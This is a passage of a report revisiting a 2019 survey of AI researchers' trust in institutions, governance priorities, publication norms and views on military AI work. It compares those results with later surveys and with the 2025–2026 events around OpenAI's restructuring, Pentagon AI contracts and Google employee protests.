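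OpenAI replaced that structure in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, described the new one in *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and held shares worth about $130 billion at the time. Investors' returns are no longer capped.

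Under the same deal, Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, and kept access to its technology until 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 2019 questionnaire treated Microsoft and OpenAI as separate organisations. A researcher who trusts one much more than the other would now have to consider how much Microsoft can influence OpenAI and how much it can do with OpenAI's technology.

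OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company, then valued at $852 billion, took a preliminary step in June 2026 but had not decided on timing. Its rival Anthropic had announced a similar step a week earlier. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies of 2026, did not exist in 2019, so the survey has no score for it.

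Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether these changes make OpenAI less trustworthy. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, says the most important is that the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop a model's release, and the committee's chair testified that it had formally requested a delay twice.

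The same group doubts that the nonprofit is independent enough to use these powers well. In September 2026, every member of its board except that chair also sat on the company's board. The agreements give OpenAI a year from the restructuring to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but it had not yet named one. A researcher rating OpenAI now would have to weigh formal safeguards that most companies lack against much stronger commercial pressure than in 2019.

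The European Union has changed by gaining some of the power that the question asked respondents to imagine. It has since passed the AI Act, which regulates AI. Not For Private Gain notes that in May 2026 OpenAI published a safety framework intended partly to comply with the law's code of practice. Researchers who rated the EU highly in 2019 did so before they had seen how it would regulate their work.

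Technology companies have also moved closer to having the influence described in the question. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026 to discuss how to govern AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts on AI's future and found that they feared AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. The experts were not specifically AI researchers, so their answers can't be used to update the scores, but they were worried about the same kind of influence that respondents had to imagine in 2019.

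### Later surveys of researchers

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and the public in the United States. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the experts lacked confidence in both companies and the government.

| Little or no confidence in | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
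| US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

In 2019, researchers trusted OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google clearly more than the US government. The Pew results show no such advantage for companies, but this doesn't mean that their reputation had fallen, because Pew asked about American companies as a group, and people could have been thinking of Facebook as much as of Google. Pew also asked whether the government could regulate *effectively*, which is partly a question about competence. The Pew survey predates the change of US administration in January 2025, so its figures for the government may be out of date.

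Among experts who doubted the government, more worried that it would regulate AI too little than too much. This is good evidence that a low trust score does not necessarily mean respondents opposed an institution's involvement in AI.

Trust in companies depended strongly on where the experts worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate. The difference in trust in companies may have skewed the 2019 scores, because academics were more likely than others to reply to that survey.

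The effect was probably small. If everyone worked either in a university or in business, and the two groups differed as they did in the Pew survey, 55.8% of a sample that was 80% academic, like the 2019 respondents, would lack confidence in companies. In a sample that was 68% academic, like the non-respondents, 53.3% would. This difference of 2.5 percentage points would hardly alter the 2019 ranking.

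*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger survey from University College London, using answers that 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers gave in the summer of 2024. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the real world.

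Few researchers named corporate power as their greatest concern. When asked what worried them most about AI, 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power, 3.2% development for profit and 2.1% the large technology companies. These categories may overlap, so together they account for at most about 9%. Researchers can evidently object to the industry's influence without considering it the main danger, and some who worried most about misuse or misinformation may also have had companies in mind.

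The London survey had a response rate of 7.6%, less than half that of the 2019 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. Its sample was also broader, including researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the sample leaned towards academia, as the 2019 survey's did.

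The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers wanted the public involved in how society uses AI, but not in the direction of research. This fits the high scores for scientific associations, since people with that view would naturally prefer to leave important decisions to scientific bodies. The report also found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

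Neither the Pew survey nor the London one published ratings of individual companies and international bodies, so the 2019 scores have no direct follow-up. Newer figures on trust in governments come from the general public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Researchers in 2019 ranked the three in the same order.

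That agreement is a reason to be cautious about the contrast between researchers and the American public. The researchers came from many countries, and more than half of those whose location was known lived outside the United States. Some of their apparent disagreement with the public, particularly over the UN, may reflect differences between Americans and people elsewhere.

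## What did they say about governance priorities, publication and military work?

Researchers and the American public disagreed about which institutions to trust but mostly agreed on which problems AI policy should address. The main exception was competition between the United States and China, which researchers rated far below every other issue. Most researchers supported discussing possible harms before publishing risky work. A large majority opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, but few objected to helping the military with logistics.

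### Thirteen issues

Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" each issue over the next ten years. Respondents used a slider from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), and each issue received between 147 and 179 ratings. The team compared the averages with those from the 2018 survey of the American public.

| Issue | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
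|---|---|---|
| Fairness and transparency in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance that violates civil liberties | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Treaties on lethal autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Accurate and transparent medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
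| AI cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Living standards of people who lose jobs to automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Fairness and transparency in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Risks from US-China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Criminal justice came first by 0.01 points, which is far too small a lead to mean anything. After Holm's correction, only four issues scored significantly lower than autonomous vehicles: value alignment, job losses, hiring and US-China competition. (The paper names critical system failure as the baseline for this comparison, but its coefficients only fit autonomous vehicles.)

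Twelve of the 13 issues had average ratings between "somewhat important" and "very important". Respondents could rate every issue highly because they didn't have to divide a budget among them or choose between them. The scores are therefore less useful for identifying researchers' top priority than for identifying the issues they considered less urgent.

Views on surveillance differed by where respondents took their first degree. Those with European degrees gave it 2.81 on average, their highest score for any issue, while those with Chinese degrees gave it 2.10, their lowest.

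The value alignment item concerned making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Its score of 2.35 is compatible with the finding that 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, because a person can think an issue deserves more attention than it gets and still consider data privacy more important. The ten-year horizon probably lowered the score, since most respondents expected human-level machine intelligence much later than that.

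Researchers gave a higher score to preventing critical failures than to the item that mentioned "human values", while the public did the opposite. The questionnaire's examples of critical failures were a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. Preventing such failures is a large part of making AI safe, so researchers may have been reacting to the phrase "human values", which is vaguer than these examples.

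Some of the gap between researchers and the public may come from the shortage of women in the field. Men made up 91% of respondents, and their ratings were 0.28 points lower than those of other respondents after the team adjusted for issue, education and workplace. If the public has a similar gender gap, a group that is 91% men would score about 0.1 points lower than an evenly split one. That is roughly half of the difference between researchers and the public on value alignment, but only a small part of the difference on US-China competition.

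### Why US-China competition came last

Zhang and colleagues suggested that their wording might have caused the low score. Researchers may have thought that the risks were real but that careful management by companies and governments wouldn't help. This is plausible, since companies and governments are themselves competing.

But the public gave the issue 2.52 when asked a similar question. Researchers also gave 2.47 to treaties on autonomous weapons, which would require the same rival governments to agree. If doubts about governments had been the main reason for the low score, researchers should have given treaties a low score too.

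Respondents all read the same wording, so it also can't explain the differences between groups. Those with Chinese first degrees gave the issue an average of 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with American degrees and 1.59 for those with European degrees. People with degrees from elsewhere in Asia averaged about 1.60, calculated by subtracting the Chinese group from the Asian one. People educated in the two competing countries therefore seem to have taken the issue more seriously, although the Chinese average is based on only 17 people.

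Nationality doesn't account for most of the gap with the public either, because researchers with American degrees were still 0.62 points below the American public. Researchers may have seen less danger in the competition. Many worked with Chinese colleagues, and some may have regarded talk of a race as political exaggeration. The survey can't confirm this. The team could have tested the effect of the wording by asking half the respondents how serious the risks were, without mentioning who should manage them.

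### Discussing harms before publication

The questionnaire defined *pre-publication review* as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to affect real decisions, such as whether to leave out part of the research.

Respondents then considered whether machine learning institutions should practise such review, taking into account the time it would require from researchers. Of the 373 who saw the question, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, while 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed. Another 6% didn't know. The paper reports total support as 59%, although the unrounded figure is closer to 60%.

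The scale had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to lean one way or say "I don't know". The questions about military work did have a neutral option, and between 14% and 36% of respondents chose it. If a quarter of the people who somewhat agreed with pre-publication review had chosen a neutral answer instead, support would have fallen to just under 50%. Opposition would have fallen too, so supporters would probably still have outnumbered opponents, but they might not have been a majority.

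Respondents were also judging a mild form of review. The definition doesn't require an outside reviewer, and authors could meet it by talking for an hour and then publishing everything. Nothing in it gives a company, government or conference the power to block a paper.

NeurIPS went somewhat further in 2020. Zhang and colleagues note that the conference required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. The research was already complete by that stage, and authors could still publish a rejected paper elsewhere.

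### What researchers should share

The team also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Respondents rated each part from 0 to 5, where 0 meant "it doesn't matter", 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share it, 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 meant that they must share it every time.

| Part of the research | Mean score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
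| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, the highest figure for any part of the research, and 22% said this of the trained model, the lowest. The average answer on trained models was about halfway between encouraging researchers to share them and expecting a very strong reason for not sharing, so the other 78% did not all favour secrecy.

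OpenAI had held back the trained model with GPT-2, and most respondents evidently did not believe that researchers must always share trained models. The survey question didn't cover reasons for withholding a model, so a respondent could have been thinking of misuse, commercial value or the trouble of hosting large files, which have very different implications for policy. Other researchers also need code, data and sometimes the model itself to check a result, so the parts that respondents were least likely to support sharing are important for replication.

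Support for pre-publication review was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research and among those who wanted it to have more priority. Neither group was significantly less supportive of sharing research openly, so people who wanted authors to reflect before publishing did not generally want them to publish less.

Opinion on trained models varied by region. Respondents with Asian first degrees averaged 4.04, against 3.16 for those with North American ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance even though each group had fewer than 50 people. The average was also higher in academia (3.54) than in industry (3.05), but the paper reports no significant difference between the two.

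### Three kinds of military work

The team asked respondents whether they supported researchers in their own country working on each of three military uses of AI for that country's military or intelligence agencies.

| Response | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
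| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The questionnaire described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Of the 306 people who saw the question about these weapons, 22 supported work on them, and academics and industry researchers opposed it about equally. The questionnaire defined surveillance work as helping intelligence agencies analyse more images, video, sound and text, and logistics work as the storage, purchase and transport of supplies, including weapons as well as food.

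Respondents had little trust in the military but did not oppose all military work. Three times as many supported logistics work as opposed it. Zhang and colleagues point to a similar result in a CSET survey, where AI professionals in the United States objected more to battlefield uses of AI than to other uses.

Views also differed somewhat by where respondents had taken their first degree. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), people with European first degrees averaged −1.46 on autonomous weapons and those with Chinese first degrees −0.89. The Chinese group slightly supported surveillance work, at 0.21, while the European group opposed it, at −0.52. These comparisons are hard to interpret because respondents judged work for the country where they did research, which was often not the country where they had studied.

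In a separate question, respondents read a description of Project Maven and rated their support for Google's decision not to renew the contract. Of 453 people, 38% strongly supported the decision, 21% somewhat supported it, and 9% opposed it. The description mentioned employees' ethical concerns but gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have raised support a little.

Maven involved analysing drone video, so it resembled the surveillance item more than the weapons item. Yet support for leaving Maven (59%) was well above opposition to surveillance work (41%). Respondents may have been thinking of the strikes that the analysis could assist. Some may also have approved of a company listening to its staff, whatever they thought of the project.

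### What opponents said they would do

The survey then asked people who opposed one of the military uses to select any actions they would take if their own organisation decided to do this research. This table gives the answers for weapons in two ways, because only the 225 opponents among the 306 people asked about weapons saw this follow-up question.

| Action | Weapons, opponents only | Weapons, everyone asked | Surveillance, everyone asked | Logistics, everyone asked |
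|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly in the media or online | 34% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 13% | 4% |

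The often-quoted 31% who would resign or threaten to resign is a share of everyone asked about weapons, including people who never saw the follow-up question and were counted as taking no action. That is reasonable for resignations but may understate milder actions, because someone who doesn't object to other people's weapons research might still prefer not to do it themselves.

Between 72% and 75% of the opponents of each use said they would avoid the project. The share who said they would resign or threaten to resign was 42% for weapons, 27% for surveillance and 18% for logistics. This suggests that respondents gave some thought to the downsides of each action and didn't just select every option.

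Even so, the answers may overstate what people would do. Resigning can mean losing a salary, a visa or years of work on a project, and respondents risked none of these by answering a survey. "Resign or threaten to resign" also combines two very different actions, since a threat can be a private remark that a manager talks someone out of. Many people like to think they would act on their principles, and respondents answered without facing practical pressures such as a mortgage or a sympathetic boss.

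The scenario was also unusually clear. In practice, employees may hear about a contract after their employer has signed it, and may not know how the customer will use the technology. Many respondents were in academia, where the scenario might have meant a weapons project in another department. A doctoral student who resigned could be unable to finish their degree.

The Maven protest gives a rough idea of the difference between intention and action. In the survey, about seven people said they would resign or threaten to resign for every ten who said they would sign a petition. At Google in 2018, about 4,000 people signed and about a dozen resigned, or about three resignations per thousand signatures. The comparison is unfair to the respondents because the Google count leaves out private threats to resign, many signatories were not AI researchers, Google gave way before most of them had to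 decide whether to leave, and Maven was not an autonomous weapon. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

Some people might also do more than they expected. A person who would never start a protest may join one when respected colleagues do, and a survey that questions people individually can't measure that.

### Company policies since 2025

The principles that Google published after Maven ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms" (quoted by DatacenterDynamics). Google adopted them in response to the protest that 59% of respondents, in effect, sided with. It removed these promises on 4 February 2025, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group that called the replacement language vague.

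The next dispute was over the Pentagon's demand to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a narrower objection than opposing them in principle. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

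Courts have split over the designation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation and cause the operation to fail.

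Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. At the start of May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies that would supply AI for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

The contracts differ in their safeguards. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first agreement led to dissent among its staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then published an added limit on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers.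 This limit matters because, according to legal experts Nolan consulted, American law currently lets the government buy such data and analyse it with AI.

Under Google's contract, its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. He thought OpenAI's terms looked stricter, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

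None of these deals closely matches the three uses in the 2019 survey. A general-purpose model can help with logistics and intelligence analysis, and "any lawful purpose" covers both. Respondents viewed those uses very differently, so their answers can't show what they would have thought of a contract that doesn't separate them.

### What employees did

On 27 April 2026, while Google was still negotiating, more than 600 of its employees asked it to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Google still signed the contract. About a week after the letter became public,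 it had around a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven letter's total.

Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it internally. Google could also point to competitors that had signed, and Anthropic's treatment had shown that refusing could harm a company.

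This weakens the argument that scarce AI talent gives researchers power over their employers. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by giving up one contract. By 2026 refusing the Pentagon's terms could put a company's other business at risk, so employees would have had to threaten a much larger loss to change its decision.

Several people did more than sign. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and criticised it publicly when it went through. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying senior colleagues before he left. People Matters reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned in June, writing that as a pacifist he had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military activities.

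Two more DeepMind employees left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings, and that the company seemed unable to veto how the Pentagon used it (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, "I feel ashamed of my work"). Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Sofia Liguori objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. In April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she had stopped work for a time, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

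Liguori's job was to make electricity grids more efficient, so she had no military project to ask to leave. Avoiding the project was the most popular action in the 2019 survey, but it is much less useful when the military buys the same general model that the whole company is improving. The anonymous DeepMind researcher similarly complained that improvements he had worked on might now help to harm people.

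These resignations amount to far less than 31% of DeepMind's researchers, let alone Google's. But they don't show that the 2019 respondents were wrong about what they would do, because Google had not announced that it would research lethal autonomous weapons, and its contract at least discourages using such weapons without human oversight. The count also omits people who left quietly.

Speaking out carries a legal risk that the questionnaire didn't cover. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) reported in November that Liguori had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. If people who leave can now speak more freely, more protest resignations could become known even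 if the number of people resigning stays the same.
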